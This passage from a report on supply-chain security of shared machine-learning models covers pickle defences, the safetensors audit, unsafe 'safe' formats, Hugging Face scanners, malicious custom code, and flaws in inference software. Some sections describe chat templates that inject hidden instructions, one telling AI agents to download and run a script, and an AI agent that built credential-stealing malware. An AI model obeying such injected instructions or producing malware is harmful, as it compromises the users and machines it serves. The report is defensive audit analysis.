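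The perfect score on malicious files is good evidence that PickleBall stops today's attacks, nearly all of which call some function that a model has no reason to use. It is weaker evidence that PickleBall would stop an attacker who knows it is in use. In principle, someone could build an attack entirely out of permitted functions, and none of the 84 files contained one. Kellas and colleagues know of no such attack and leave the question open.

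### Conversion to safetensors

The fourth defence removes the instructions from the file. A safetensors file opens with a header of at most 100 MB that lists the name, type, shape and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. The format has no way to name a function, so nobody needs to maintain a list of safe or unsafe ones.

Conversion "wrongly blocks" everything in a pickle file that isn't a block of numbers. This probably matters little for most models. PyTorch's loader accepted about 85% of the repositories in the larger sample, which suggests those files hold little besides numbers and simple settings. For a YOLO or flair model, though, someone has to change the library to rebuild the missing objects from its own code.

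Conversion can also leave pickle files behind. Kellas and colleagues found fine-tuned versions of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models that included a pickle file of training settings, even though the original developers had released the weights in safetensors. An auditor therefore has to check every file in the repository, including those most users never load.

Converting a pickle file is risky because an ordinary conversion program has to load the file first, and a malicious file then runs its code on the machine doing the converting. Researchers at the security company HiddenLayer found a way to abuse Hugging Face's conversion service to tamper with other people's models, according to TechRadar's *AI models could be attacked, flawed by this Hugging Face security issue*. Anyone who converts files professionally should do it on an isolated machine with a restricted loader.

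### The audit of safetensors

Safetensors is one of the few parts of this system that has had a proper audit. Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues (2023) at Trail of Bits published the results in *Safetensors Library Security Assessment*. Two of the firm's consultants spent the week of 20 March 2023 reading the code by hand, running automated tools over it, and writing tests to check that data read from a file matched what had been written to it.

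It is unclear who paid for the audit. The report names EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, as the client, but EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* says that Hugging Face "ordered" it in collaboration with EleutherAI and the company Stability AI. The price is not public, so the effort is the more useful figure for budgeting similar work.

The auditors reported ten problems. They rated none as high severity, three as medium, three as low and three as informational, and they left one unrated. The most interesting was that the library did not check for extra data after the last block of numbers. Someone could append a second file of a different kind, so that one program would read a harmless model and another would read something else. To demonstrate this, the auditors published their report as a PDF that is also a working ZIP archive containing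 four such combined files.

The unrated problem was in the script that converts PyTorch files to safetensors. The script loaded pickle files without restriction, but the auditors did not know whether Hugging Face ran it on its own servers, so they could not say how serious the problem was. EleutherAI announced that the audit found no critical flaw leading to arbitrary code execution. That is a fair description of the safetensors loader, but the conversion script in the same repository could run an attacker's code.

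Hugging Face's developers had resolved nine of the ten problems when the auditors checked on 26 April, about a month after the draft report. The library now rejects files with surplus data, but the developers only added a warning and a confirmation message to the conversion script. They fixed the tenth problem, about empty blocks of numbers, and then undid the fix because PyTorch and other libraries produce such blocks legitimately. Trail of Bits also recommended replacing the header's text notation, JSON, because different programs can read an ambiguous JSON file differently. Hugging Face's April 2026 description of the format still includes a JSON header.

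Trail of Bits audited one version of the safetensors library in 2023, more than three years ago. Hugging Face plans to add faster ways of loading weights directly onto graphics processors and support for more kinds of compressed numbers. These additions will bring new code that the 2023 audit did not cover. An auditor should probably review the library again before PyTorch adopts safetensors in its core, which the two teams are working towards.

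### Formats presented as safe

Safetensors is safe because it can express very little. Developers of some other formats claim they are safe even though they save a complete model, including its structure, and the record of these formats is much worse. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) examined how five popular machine-learning frameworks and five hosts handle shared models. They then looked for flaws in the two formats that their makers advertised as a secure way to share whole models: Keras's, with its "safe mode", and Skops, which Hugging Face introduced for models built with the library scikit-learn.

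They found six previously unknown flaws, three in each format, that let a model file run arbitrary code during loading. Both formats avoid pickle and describe the model in JSON, which specifies the Python classes and functions the loader should use. The loader is therefore still following instructions from an untrusted source, though many people take JSON to be harmless text. In some cases the loader checked one part of the description and then acted on a different part.

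The simplest flaw was that Keras ignored the safe mode setting when it opened files in an older format that it still supports. Users who had asked for protection got none and saw no warning. Google's security team first declined to fix this and told Digregorio and colleagues that it no longer regarded safe mode as a security boundary. "Models are code," the team wrote. The Keras developers disagreed with that decision and extended safe mode to the old format in version 3.11.3. The Skops developers also fixed the three flaws found in their software.

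Formats that save a whole model have this weakness to different degrees, and a loader has more to check when the format can express more. ONNX, a format for moving models between frameworks, can contain only a limited set of predefined operations. Digregorio and colleagues consider it unlikely to allow arbitrary code, though many scikit-learn models cannot be converted to it.

The names of these settings seem to affect how people behave. Digregorio and colleagues asked 53 people with experience of sharing or loading models how comfortable they would be running certain lines of code. Average comfort was 4.5 out of 10 with Keras's safe mode off and 7.8 with it on. The number who worried about arbitrary code fell from 44 to 8. The sample is small and came from social media and personal contacts, but the difference is large. A law that certified formats as "safe" could easily have the same effect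 on a larger scale.

### What Hugging Face scans for

Hugging Face runs several scanners. It uses ClamAV, a free antivirus program, to check for malware and Picklescan to check pickle files. JFrog, a software-security company, says Hugging Face built Picklescan with Microsoft. Another scan looks for passwords and keys uploaded by accident. Protect AI has scanned public repositories with its commercial product, Guardian, since October 2024, and JFrog's scanner tries to determine whether the code it finds is malicious. In October 2025 VirusTotal (2025), a malware-analysis service, announced that it would connect its analysis to Hugging Face's site.

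The page for each file shows the worst result that any scanner gives. Digregorio and colleagues tested this system with Hugging Face's permission, several weeks after the flaws they had found became public. They uploaded six files, one for each flaw. Three were labelled "Unsafe", and one got no final label because a scanner never finished. Hugging Face labelled the other two "Safe", although they had not been checked. They were Skops files, and no scanner on the site could read that format, even though Hugging Face had introduced it.

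The scanners also raised false alarms. A Keras model can include a layer of custom Python, and two test models were rated "Unsafe" even though their custom layers did nothing. Taking the worst result from several scanners catches more bad files, but it also keeps every scanner's false alarms.

### What the totals mean

The figure usually quoted for the size of the problem comes from Protect AI, which as of 1 April 2025 had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. That is about seven issues per flagged model, so the 352,000 figure is a count of warnings, not dangerous files. The flagged models amount to about 3.7% of the repositories.

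Very few of those 51,700 are likely to be attacks. Protect AI says it treats any ability to run code as unsafe "regardless of intent", because an attacker can disguise harmful code as something innocent. That is a reasonable policy for a scanner, but it means the total mostly measures how many models could run code. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* says that code inside model weights "is not always malicious", and JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* warns that Hugging Face's "Dangerous" marking includes harmless models and misses some malicious ones. For comparison, Digregorio and colleagues cite research that found 91 malicious models in three months of monitoring Hugging Face.

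False alarms dominate when malicious models are rare. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 pickle models are malicious, a made-up figure, and a scanner performs as ModelScan did in the test. It would catch 89 of the malicious models, but it would also flag 6.3% of the 99,900 harmless ones, or about 6,300. Only about one in 70 flagged models would be malicious, and the ratio would be worse if attacks were rarer.

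A compulsory audit should therefore have an expert examine any file that a scanner flags, and should not treat the scan result itself as a pass or a fail.

### What a rule on formats could replace

For pickle files, a rule would be better than an audit in which paid experts decide whether each file is harmless. A law could require that the weights of any widely used model be in a format that cannot specify a function to call, and that the repository contain no pickle files. A host could check this automatically for every upload, at very little cost and without judging anyone's intent.

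The rule should depend on whether a model file can run code when loaded. It should not simply ban pickle or list formats that their makers call secure. A ban on pickle alone would have let through most of the Keras and Skops files that Digregorio and colleagues built. The check should also read the whole file and reject surplus data, as the safetensors library has done since its audit. In November 2026 a researcher scanned Hugging Face's 3.27 million public models and found five malicious repositories of GGUF files, with 2,428 downloads in total. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in the largest of the campaigns behind them, the uploader had put a Windows program after the last block of numbers.

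The main objection is that old models are the hardest to convert and also among the most downloaded. Some of their developers no longer maintain them and will not respond to a legal notice. The host could convert these files itself, and anyone could check the result by loading both versions on an isolated machine and comparing the numbers, which should match exactly. Models that need saved Python objects could be exempt if they load under a published list of permitted functions that an expert has read. Because YOLO is popular, the exemption would get a lot of use at first, but a deadline would give YOLO's developers a reason to change the library.

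Some of the money this saves should go to auditing the loaders. A format rule makes security depend on the few programs that read the permitted formats, and a flaw in one of them would affect every model it loads. Two person-weeks of audit work on safetensors covered a library that now loads tens of thousands of models. Spending the same time on one model's pickle file would be poor value.

A format rule would not cover Python files in the repository. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a malicious repository that had no weights and drew no warning from Hugging Face. The rule also would not help when the software that opens a repository ignores the user's settings. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* reports this problem in a library with about seven million downloads a month.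 A backdoor in the weights also survives conversion to safetensors, because the conversion keeps the weights' values unchanged.

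## Code, chat templates and extra data shipped with a model

Even if every weights file were in a safe format, a repository could still do harm. It can include Python code that the user agrees to run. Its chat template can send instructions to the model without the user seeing them. Somebody can also attach extra data, such as a Windows program, to the end of a model file. Attackers used all three methods in 2026, and they are much easier to check for than problems in the weights.

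### Custom code

Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, looked for custom code on five platforms: Hugging Face, OpenCSG, ModelScope, and two small collections, OpenMMLab and PyTorch Hub. On the three large platforms, they counted a repository if it had a custom-code tag or contained files whose names make loading libraries run them automatically. They found 46,097 repositories. That is only 1.74% of the models on Hugging Face, but developers there created 4,898 such repositories in April 2025, up from a few dozen a month in late 2022.

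Much of the Python in these repositories never runs when a model loads. Siddiq and colleagues therefore traced which files call which others, starting from the ones that load first, and narrowed 128,487 files to 67,009. They then ran Bandit, Semgrep and CodeQL, three static analysers that search code for weaknesses without running it. They also used YARA, with 7,657 rules, to check files for patterns associated with malware. The table shows how many repositories triggered at least one warning.

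| Platform | Repositories with custom code | Bandit | Semgrep | CodeQL | YARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 36,697 | 2,824 (7.7%) | 1,691 (4.6%) | 1,894 (5.2%) | 2,562 (7.0%) |
| OpenCSG | 6,165 | 1,968 (31.9%) | 280 (4.5%) | 31 (0.5%) | 24 (0.4%) |
| ModelScope | 3,193 | 215 (6.7%) | 509 (15.9%) | 161 (5.0%) | 200 (6.3%) |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 12 (75%) | 2 (12.5%) | 0 | 12 (75%) |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 12 (46.2%) | 10 (38.5%) | 0 | 3 (11.5%) |

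The Bandit, Semgrep and CodeQL columns count weaknesses, meaning careless code that an attacker might exploit, and most of the warnings are minor. On Hugging Face, 78% of Bandit's warnings concern `assert`, a common Python statement for checking assumptions, and Bandit rates these warnings as low severity. Its most frequent high-severity warning came up only 56 times. Semgrep's warnings are more serious. Most concern code that loads or saves pickle files, and 494 concern a function that runs text as code.

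About 98% of CodeQL's warnings on Hugging Face are of one type, a comparison of secrets that could leak information through its timing. Siddiq and colleagues take this as a sign of poor security habits. But CodeQL may be mistaking a language model's tokens, which are pieces of text, for login credentials, which is what "token" means in most software.

The YARA column counts signature matches, which are not necessarily malware. On Hugging Face, 83% of the matches were to a signature for a 3D-drawing file format, and the next most common rules respond to signs of virtual machines. Siddiq and colleagues do not treat any of this as clear evidence of malware. They also tried ClamAV, Picklescan, ModelScan and a similar tool called ModelAudit, none of which flagged anything in the code that runs at loading. Those tools mostly inspect saved model files, however, so the lack of findings is weak evidence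 that the code is harmless. The study shows that careless custom code is common but doesn't establish how often the code is malicious.

Some of the code shipped with models is malicious. In October 2026 the security company Pluto Security reported 31 malicious repositories from seven Hugging Face accounts (Antipov, 2026, *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*). The uploader passed them off as small test versions of Alibaba's Qwen2, apparently to reach people who run models on servers with graphics processors. If the user allowed custom code, the repository's code ran before any model loaded. The most popular repository contained no model, only a script that installed a hidden cryptocurrency miner. It had 28,412 downloads by 28 October, and Hugging Face's scanners had not flagged it.

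Hugging Face and ModelScope deleted the accounts they knew about, and 19 more repositories appeared within days. The attacker's main wallet received only about $5,000, so the downloads may have led to few working infections. Pluto Security warns that the number of downloads is not the number of infected servers.

In November an AI agent running on GPT-5.4 published a fake Llama model whose code stole credentials. ThreatRoundup reports that the first machine the code compromised was the one used to build it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog's investigation found no sign of any other victims.

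### How an auditor reads the code

The auditor would start from the Python files named in the configuration file and follow the calls from there, much as Siddiq and colleagues did. Legitimate model code defines the layers, prepares text or images, and does arithmetic on blocks of numbers. It rarely needs to contact a website, start another program, read files outside its own folder, or decode a hidden string and run the result. If the code does any of these things, the developer should have to explain why. The auditor would then load the model on an isolated machine and record what it tries to open or contact.

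Reading the code matters because the platforms offer little protection once it is running. Siddiq and colleagues found that none of the five platforms fully isolates custom code from the rest of the user's machine. Hugging Face's verified badge confirms an organisation's identity but not that anyone has reviewed its code. OpenMMLab has people review every contribution, which is manageable with only 16 repositories.

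Some users also misunderstand the setting that permits custom code. Siddiq and colleagues read 612 developer discussions about it and found that some people thought it only let the library read a model's description. Refusing permission hasn't always kept custom code from running. The Diffusers flaws mentioned earlier are examples, and SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026) describes another in Transformers.

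### The fake Privacy Filter

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text, according to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits 1* (2026). Within weeks, somebody published a malicious imitation on Hugging Face as Open-OSS/privacy-filter. HiddenLayer, the security company that discovered the imitation, published the fullest account of it in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026).

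The preparations seem to have started by 24 April, when an account called anthfu uploaded six repositories named after Qwen, DeepSeek and other models. Each contained a malicious loading script nearly identical to the one in the later fake. HiddenLayer does not say when the fake itself was uploaded, but its download figures suggest 6 or 7 May.

The model card was almost a word-for-word copy of OpenAI's. The main difference was an instruction to download the repository and run a script. On Windows, the script downloaded and installed a program that stole saved passwords, login cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. On macOS and Linux, the attack failed silently.

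In under 18 hours the repository collected about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes and reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list. HiddenLayer considers these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". The names of 657 of the 667 accounts that liked the repository fit one of two patterns typical of automatic generation. HiddenLayer found the malicious code on 7 May and published the first version of its advisory that day, while the repository was still trending. It also reported the repository to Hugging Face, which removed it. The updated advisory, dated 8 May, gives no estimate of how many people ran the script.

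This attack did not involve the trust_remote_code setting, because users ran the script by hand. Siddiq and colleagues' search for particular file names would probably have missed it. An auditor therefore has to read the instructions on the model card and every script they mention, as well as the files a library loads automatically.

The script also fetched its commands from a public website, so the attacker could change the malware without changing the repository or its file hashes. An auditor who tested the script might have seen it fetch something harmless that day. The safest rule is to fail any repository whose code downloads and runs further code, unless the download is fixed to a known hash.

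### Chat templates

A chat template is also a program, but normally a very limited one that only produces text. JFrog knows of one public case in which loading a GGUF model's template could run code on the user's computer, through a flaw in old versions of the llama-cpp-python library. The more general worry is that a template determines the model's input.

Hodgkinson's *Trust at Inference Time* gives a deliberately crude example of a template with an instruction to add a particular default password whenever someone asks the model to write login code. The user's request is innocent and the weights are unchanged, but the resulting program has a security hole. This is a backdoor in the sense used earlier, except that it consists of readable text.

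Moving to safetensors does not remove the problem. Spectrum Security, quoted by 黃 (2026) in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, points out that safetensors models keep their conversation settings in a separate file, which an attacker can alter just as easily.

Templates are probably the easiest part of a repository to audit, because they are short. Pillar Security's *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* notes that they also behave predictably and that anyone who reads one can see the conditions in it. An auditor could work roughly like this:

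1. Extract the template from the model file itself. Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* warns that a repository can display a clean template online while the downloaded file contains another.
2. Compare it with the original developer's template and ask for a reason for each difference.
3. Read every fixed sentence that the template adds to a conversation.
4. Check each condition. Templates commonly depend on who is speaking or whether the model has tools. One that depends on particular words in the user's message is suspicious.
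5. Run sample conversations through the template and read the text that the model would receive.

Hodgkinson, who works with software from the data-analysis company Splunk, tried to find out how common bad templates are. In January 2026 Hugging Face listed 156,838 GGUF models, with about 219,000 files from more than 2,500 accounts. He wrote a program that read only the first 20 MB or so of each file, where the template is. Removing duplicates left about 1,200 distinct records, and grouping similar ones left roughly 50 unique templates worth reviewing by hand.

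He judged none of them malicious. Where the template in a file differed from the one on the model's page, the differences were in style or structure, or the uploader had adapted the model for different software. He concluded that poisoned templates were a plausible risk that nobody seemed to be exploiting yet.

Other searches mostly agree that bad templates are rare. An earlier scan described on Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source projects, covered more than 116,000 GGUF models and identified one dangerous template, which was a researcher's own exploit. About 70 others contained suspicious text. That scan mainly looked for templates that run code, whereas *Canary*, a web page about another scan, covers templates that only change the model's output. It claims 24 malicious templates among 185,000 models and no false positives. If so, Hodgkinson's all-clear was too generous or came too early.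 But these are the scanner's own figures, and some of the 24 could be researchers' demonstrations. Even if all 24 are malicious, they amount to only about one model in 7,700.

The cost of an audit depends more on the number of different templates than on the number of models, because a host could approve a template once and recognise its hash in every later copy. Pillar Security counted about 2,600 compressed models with distinct templates in January 2026, more than Hodgkinson's 50, probably in part because he grouped similar ones. If each template takes ten minutes to read, which is a guess, one person could read them all in about eleven weeks.

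### Data after the end of the model

A GGUF file begins with a description of its contents, including the type, size and position of each block of numbers. Programs such as llama.cpp and Ollama use this description to find the blocks and never read past the last one. If somebody adds another file to the end, the model works normally and the user gets no warning.

To check for extra data, the auditor's program reads the description, works out where the last block should end, allows for any padding the format permits, and compares the result with the file's actual length. If the blocks end at 5,000 MB and the file is 5,011 MB long, the extra 11 MB does not belong there, and the auditor can reject the file without finding out what it is. This check needs no list of known malware, and it would not cause many false alarms, since an honest uploader has little reason to add anything.

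Data attached to a model is harmless until something extracts and runs it. In the case that made this trick widely known, the chat template provided a way to do both.

### The Malspark scan

A project called Malspark found the five malicious GGUF repositories mentioned in the section on model files. A security researcher who uses the name Root0ne published its results on 27 November 2026. The project scanned all 3,273,389 model repositories that were public on Hugging Face the day before, including 226,310 with GGUF files. The five malicious repositories came from two accounts.

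According to Faisal, the account Mir2k uploaded two "uncensored" models on 22 and 24 November, each with an 11.47 MB Windows program attached to the end of its file. On 26 November the account rewrote both models' chat templates twice, about nine hours apart. From then on, each model began every reply with a command that would extract and start the program, which could steal passwords and give an outsider control of the computer.

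Users were infected only if they copied the command and ran it, according to the Russian news report *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян*. That probably limited the number of victims, although many people paste commands from a chatbot without reading them closely.

The second account, timdedid, used an attack that did not require deceiving a person. On 21 and 22 November it published three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model, with nothing attached to the files. When a user's message contained certain everyday phrases, the chat template inserted a false system instruction to download and run a script, aimed at AI agents that can run commands by themselves. Malspark could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

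Accounts differ on how the first campaign started. Faisal describes files that carried the program from the beginning, while 黃 writes that they were clean at first and attracted users before the attacker changed them. Both say that the template change on 26 November put the attack in place. A check of file lengths on the day of upload would have caught the files Faisal describes but not the clean ones 黃 describes.

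No one seems to have independently confirmed Malspark's analysis of the malware. Hugging Face disabled all five repositories for breaking its content policy, which suggests that it found the report credible but doesn't confirm the details. The only outside check Faisal mentions was of the download count, which had risen from 2,428 to 2,807 by 28 November. Ollama's public library still had a copy of one timdedid model at that point.

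Hugging Face may also host malicious repositories beyond these five. The scanner that Root0ne released, gguf-radar, checks for attached data and bad templates. It would not detect a backdoor in the weights, and the press accounts do not describe any review of custom code.

### Reading only the start and end of each file

The GGUF repositories in the scan held 2.56 petabytes of weights, an average of about 11 GB each. Downloading them all over a one-gigabit connection would take about 237 days. But the chat template and the description of the blocks are at the start of a file, and attached data is at the end. Web servers can send a chosen part of a file and report its total length, so a scanner can skip the middle. According to 黃, gguf-radar inspects files on Hugging Face this way.

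If a scanner reads 20 MB per file, as Hodgkinson's did, and each repository has one file, the total falls to about 4.5 terabytes, less than 0.2% of the original amount. Downloading that would take about ten hours on the same connection. A real scan takes longer because many repositories have several files and Hugging Face limits how quickly outsiders can make requests. Hodgkinson's program needed about ten seconds per repository. Even so, one person with ordinary equipment can check every GGUF model on the site. Hugging Face could do it more easily because it already has the files, and it could repeat the check whenever a file changes.

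The method takes little work only because it doesn't cover the weights. If the auditor finds a bad chat template or extra data, they can reject the file without reading further. Otherwise, they still have to examine the weights, which takes much more work.

### New models and late changes

An audit of the most-downloaded models would probably have missed all five of Malspark's repositories. They had 2,428 downloads in total, while the least popular of the 3,000 models in Friedman's sample had about 71,000 in a month. None of the five was more than a week old. The fake Qwen2 model with the miner had 28,412 downloads, which would not have put it on the audit list either.

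The fake Privacy Filter is an exception. Its 244,000 downloads would have passed a threshold of 200,000 a month on its first day, so a law based on raw download counts would have required an audit. But Hugging Face removed it long before an auditor could have signed a contract.

The Mir2k models show a second weakness. An auditor who examined their templates on 25 November would have found nothing wrong, but anyone who downloaded the latest files a day later would have received the new template. Users who kept to the 25 November version would have avoided it.

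Audits of popular models can still be useful despite these cases. Malicious code from a trusted developer's hijacked account would reach many more people than code from an unknown account, and, as Siddiq and colleagues point out, users would be more inclined to let it run. So far, though, the attackers described here have mostly used new accounts and imitations, which are very easy to replace.

An automatic check of every upload and change, whatever the model's popularity, would be a better requirement for templates and attached data. Custom code is harder to check because Hugging Face's scanners missed the miner, so somebody has to read the code. Even at the peak in April 2025, developers created about 160 repositories with custom code a day on Hugging Face, and many were probably copies or variants of famous models with the same Python files. If the host recognised files that a reviewer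 had already approved, a small team might be able to read the rest, starting with those from new accounts.

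## Vulnerable libraries and inference software

Auditing the Python files in model repositories covers only the top layer of the software. Those files call libraries that other people maintain, which call older libraries, some written long before language models existed. Thousands of models depend on the same few libraries, so one audit of a library can benefit every model that uses it, as the safetensors audit did.

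### From the model file to the answer

A server that answers questions about text, pictures and video might use these parts:

| Part | What it does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Loading library | Reads the configuration and weights and builds the model | Transformers |
| Tokenizer library | Turns text into numbers and back | Hugging Face's Tokenizers |
| Media decoder | Turns pictures and video into numbers | Pillow, OpenCV, FFmpeg |
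| Inference engine | Schedules requests, manages memory and runs the model | vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp |
| Numerical library | Does the arithmetic on the processor or graphics chip | PyTorch |

The divisions are not strict. llama.cpp, which many people use on personal computers, does most of these jobs itself.

The inference engine is the part that has changed most with language models. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025) attributes the speed of these engines to several complex optimisations. One is batching, which means processing several users' requests together. Engines also keep a KV cache, a store of intermediate results for text the model has already read, to avoid recomputing those results for every new token. Both techniques save a lot of computing, but they make different users' requests share memory.

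Most flaws in this software are probably of familiar kinds that ordinary software auditors already know how to look for. *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (2025) collected 529 vulnerabilities from 77 projects and classified the causes of 98 that were specific to language models. In *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025), the most common type of vulnerability was denial of service, in which an attacker makes a program hang or crash.

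### How a dependency check works

A dependency check looks for known flaws in the libraries that a model needs. It has four steps:

1. List every component and its exact version. The auditor installs the model on a clean machine, as a user would, and records everything that arrives, including libraries that only another library needs. Some packages contain their own copy of a further library, and these copies are easy to miss.
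2. Match the list against databases of known vulnerabilities. Most publicly known flaws have a CVE number, an identifier in a common catalogue, and the databases record which versions each one affects. A program can do this step in minutes.
3. Test whether the vulnerable code is reached. The flaw may be in a function that this model never uses, or may matter only with certain settings. Somebody has to trace the calls or run the model and watch.
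4. Report and fix. The usual fix is to install a newer version and repeat the tests, in case the model no longer works properly with it. If the auditor has found a new flaw, the library's maintainers need a private report before anybody publishes the details.

A machine-readable version of the list from the first step is called a software bill of materials, or SBOM. Despite mandates in the US and the EU, the vast majority of open-source applications come without one, according to Help Net Security's *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (2026). An SBOM shows which components are present, but not whether they are secure or still maintained.

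An AI bill of materials adds the model and its data to the list. In *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) want it to include the model's architecture and known weaknesses, the origin and processing of the training data, and any known vulnerabilities in the components. They consider the format still immature as a record of security information. The training data entry would be nearly empty for most open-weight models, because that data is secret.

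Matching library versions against known flaws also misses dangerous behaviour that a library's developers regard as normal. TensorFlow's SavedModel format can run arbitrary code by design, as Digregorio and colleagues point out, so there may be no vulnerability record for a scanner to match. A newly hijacked library would also pass the check until someone reported it. Attackers once published malicious versions of a package from Ultralytics, which makes popular image-recognition software, and these versions installed hidden cryptocurrency miners. Nguyen and colleagues describe how users worked out what had happened through public discussions.

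### A flaw in vLLM

GitLab's advisory *CVE-2026-22778* (2 February 2026) describes a flaw that let an outsider take over a vLLM server by sending it a link to a malicious video. The flaw affects versions from 0.8.3 up to but not including 0.14.1 and has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10.

The attack combined two faults. The first was an error message that revealed where vLLM kept data in memory. Operating systems randomise these locations to make attacks harder. NVD's *CVE-2026-22778 Detail*, the US government's record of the flaw, estimates that the leak cut the number of guesses an attacker needed from four billion to about eight. The second fault was in FFmpeg, a video library that vLLM uses through OpenCV. One of FFmpeg's decoders could write past the end of the memory set aside for it.

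The attack worked only if the server was running a model that accepts video and the attacker could send it requests. vLLM doesn't require authentication by default, and GitLab warns that requiring a key did not stop the attack. Version 0.14.1 fixed the problem. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* lists three of the company's AI products as at risk and offers no workaround, so operators had to upgrade.

An audit would have had to cover the serving software as well as the model repository to reveal this flaw. The repository's weights, code and template could all be free of flaws, and its list of libraries doesn't have to include vLLM, since the user chooses the engine.

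A dependency check of the whole server might have given some early warning. MITRE's *CVE-2025-9951* (2025) recorded the FFmpeg fault on 9 September 2025, nearly five months before the vLLM advisory. If the auditor's list had gone as deep as FFmpeg, the second step would have found a match, and in the third the auditor would have asked whether strangers' videos reached that decoder. The leaking error message was a new flaw that could be found only by reviewing or testing vLLM itself.

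Fixes can also take a long time to reach users. Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-9951* (2025) lists the FFmpeg fault as fixed in release 24.04, but the developers decided not to fix 18.04, 20.04 and 22.04 because the change was "too intrusive". If a Python package contains its own copy of FFmpeg, updating the operating system's copy does not fix the one in the package.

The third step, testing whether the code is reached, prevents many false alarms. NVD's description of the vLLM flaw omits that the model must accept video. A program that only compares versions would therefore warn operators of text-only models such as DeepSeek V3.2, although GitLab says servers running such models are not affected. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2014* (2026) describes another vLLM flaw that could let an attacker run code, but only if the operator had turned on tool use and chosen the component meant for reading tool requests from Qwen3-Coder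 models. An auditor of a Qwen3-Coder model could have noticed the problem by checking the start command that users were told to copy, but the flaw was irrelevant to most other models.

### Faults that appear only when many people use a server

Dependency checks find only flaws that somebody has already reported. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents GRIEF, a program that looks for new flaws in inference engines by fuzzing, which means sending them many varied inputs and watching for failures. GRIEF sends valid requests, rather than the malformed data most fuzzers send, and varies their timing so that they overlap, compete for memory or get cancelled halfway.

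Zhao and colleagues ran it on vLLM and SGLang for eight hours each. They report 15 potential vulnerabilities. The engines' developers have confirmed 10, and two have CVE numbers. (The breakdown by type adds up to only 13.) The largest group, with seven confirmed cases, is failures to keep requests separate. In one case, leftover data in the KV cache caused a user's answer to contain a wrong value from somebody else's request. In a vLLM test, one user's requests made other users wait 1,361 times as long for the first token and then stalled them completely, while the server reported no error.

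Language models are somewhat unpredictable, so a changed answer doesn't prove that the engine is at fault. GRIEF replays a suspicious sequence with the randomness switched off and finds the first token that differs. If the model rated the two tokens almost equally likely, GRIEF treats the difference as noise. If the original token was very unlikely in the clean replay, GRIEF reports a fault.

Testing a model by itself would miss these faults, because each request is harmless and the model answers it correctly when nobody else is using the server. Zhao and colleagues used a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, to find faults in engines that also run the largest models. An auditor can therefore do much of this work on modest hardware, and only once per version of the engine.

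Users may not know whether a problem comes from the model's weights or from the software that runs it. Nguyen and colleagues found a discussion on the page for Meta's Llama 3.3 in which developers said they had received what looked like other people's code and chat fragments. The cause is unclear, but a fault in the serving software seems more likely than one in the weights.

### What developers report

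Nguyen and colleagues studied which security problems come up in practice. They started with 687,653 models on Hugging Face, found 8,972 links between models and GitHub projects, and collected about 2.2 million discussions from the two sites. They trained a small language model to identify discussions related to security, and it classified 312,868 as such. The researchers then read and categorised a sample of 753, after removing 116 that the model had wrongly included.

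One discussion can raise several issues, so the table counts mentions.

| Category | Mentions of issues | Mentions of solutions |
|---|---|---|
| System and software | 945 | 369 |
| External tools and libraries | 339 | 289 |
| Model | 164 | 33 |
| Data | 77 | 6 |

These figures do not show what share of issues developers fixed. A "solution" may be only a suggestion, and a solution in the software category may address a problem in the model category. Even so, the contrast between the two categories is large. Vulnerable or untrustworthy libraries came up in 24% of the discussions, and almost as many discussions included remedies for them, usually upgrading, removing or replacing the library. For problems in the model itself, people mostly suggested rewording the prompt or filtering the output, which does not change the weights.

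The study defines security broadly. Its most common issue, with 325 mentions, is incompatibility between files, libraries or machines, which many people would call an ordinary bug. This is probably one reason only 320 of the 312,868 discussions, about 0.1%, refer to a CVE number. But some real flaws surely never get a CVE number, and a check based on CVE databases will miss them.

### What AI tools find, and at what price

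AI systems can now look for new flaws in open-source code by themselves. In the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, seven finalist teams built systems to find and repair flaws without human help. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems searched 54 million lines of code in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. They found 54 of these (86%) and repaired 43 (68%). They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and produced 11 patches for real flaws. DARPA first announced that there were 70 planted flaws, so older accounts give lower percentages.

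The usually quoted price of $152 per task is the average cost per success, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. A success could be a demonstration of a flaw, a patch, an assessment of somebody else's bug report, or a bundle of these, and several teams could succeed on the same flaw, so $152 is not the cost of finding a flaw. Together, the teams spent $359,000 on computing, including $82,000 on language models, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 different flaws. That figure is too high for a single system, since seven were duplicating each other's work, but it leaves out the cost of staff and the two years of development.

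It is also uncertain how well these results apply to inference engines. The contest covered projects in C and Java, according to *SoK* (2026), an academic analysis of it. FFmpeg is written in C, but much of vLLM is in Python.

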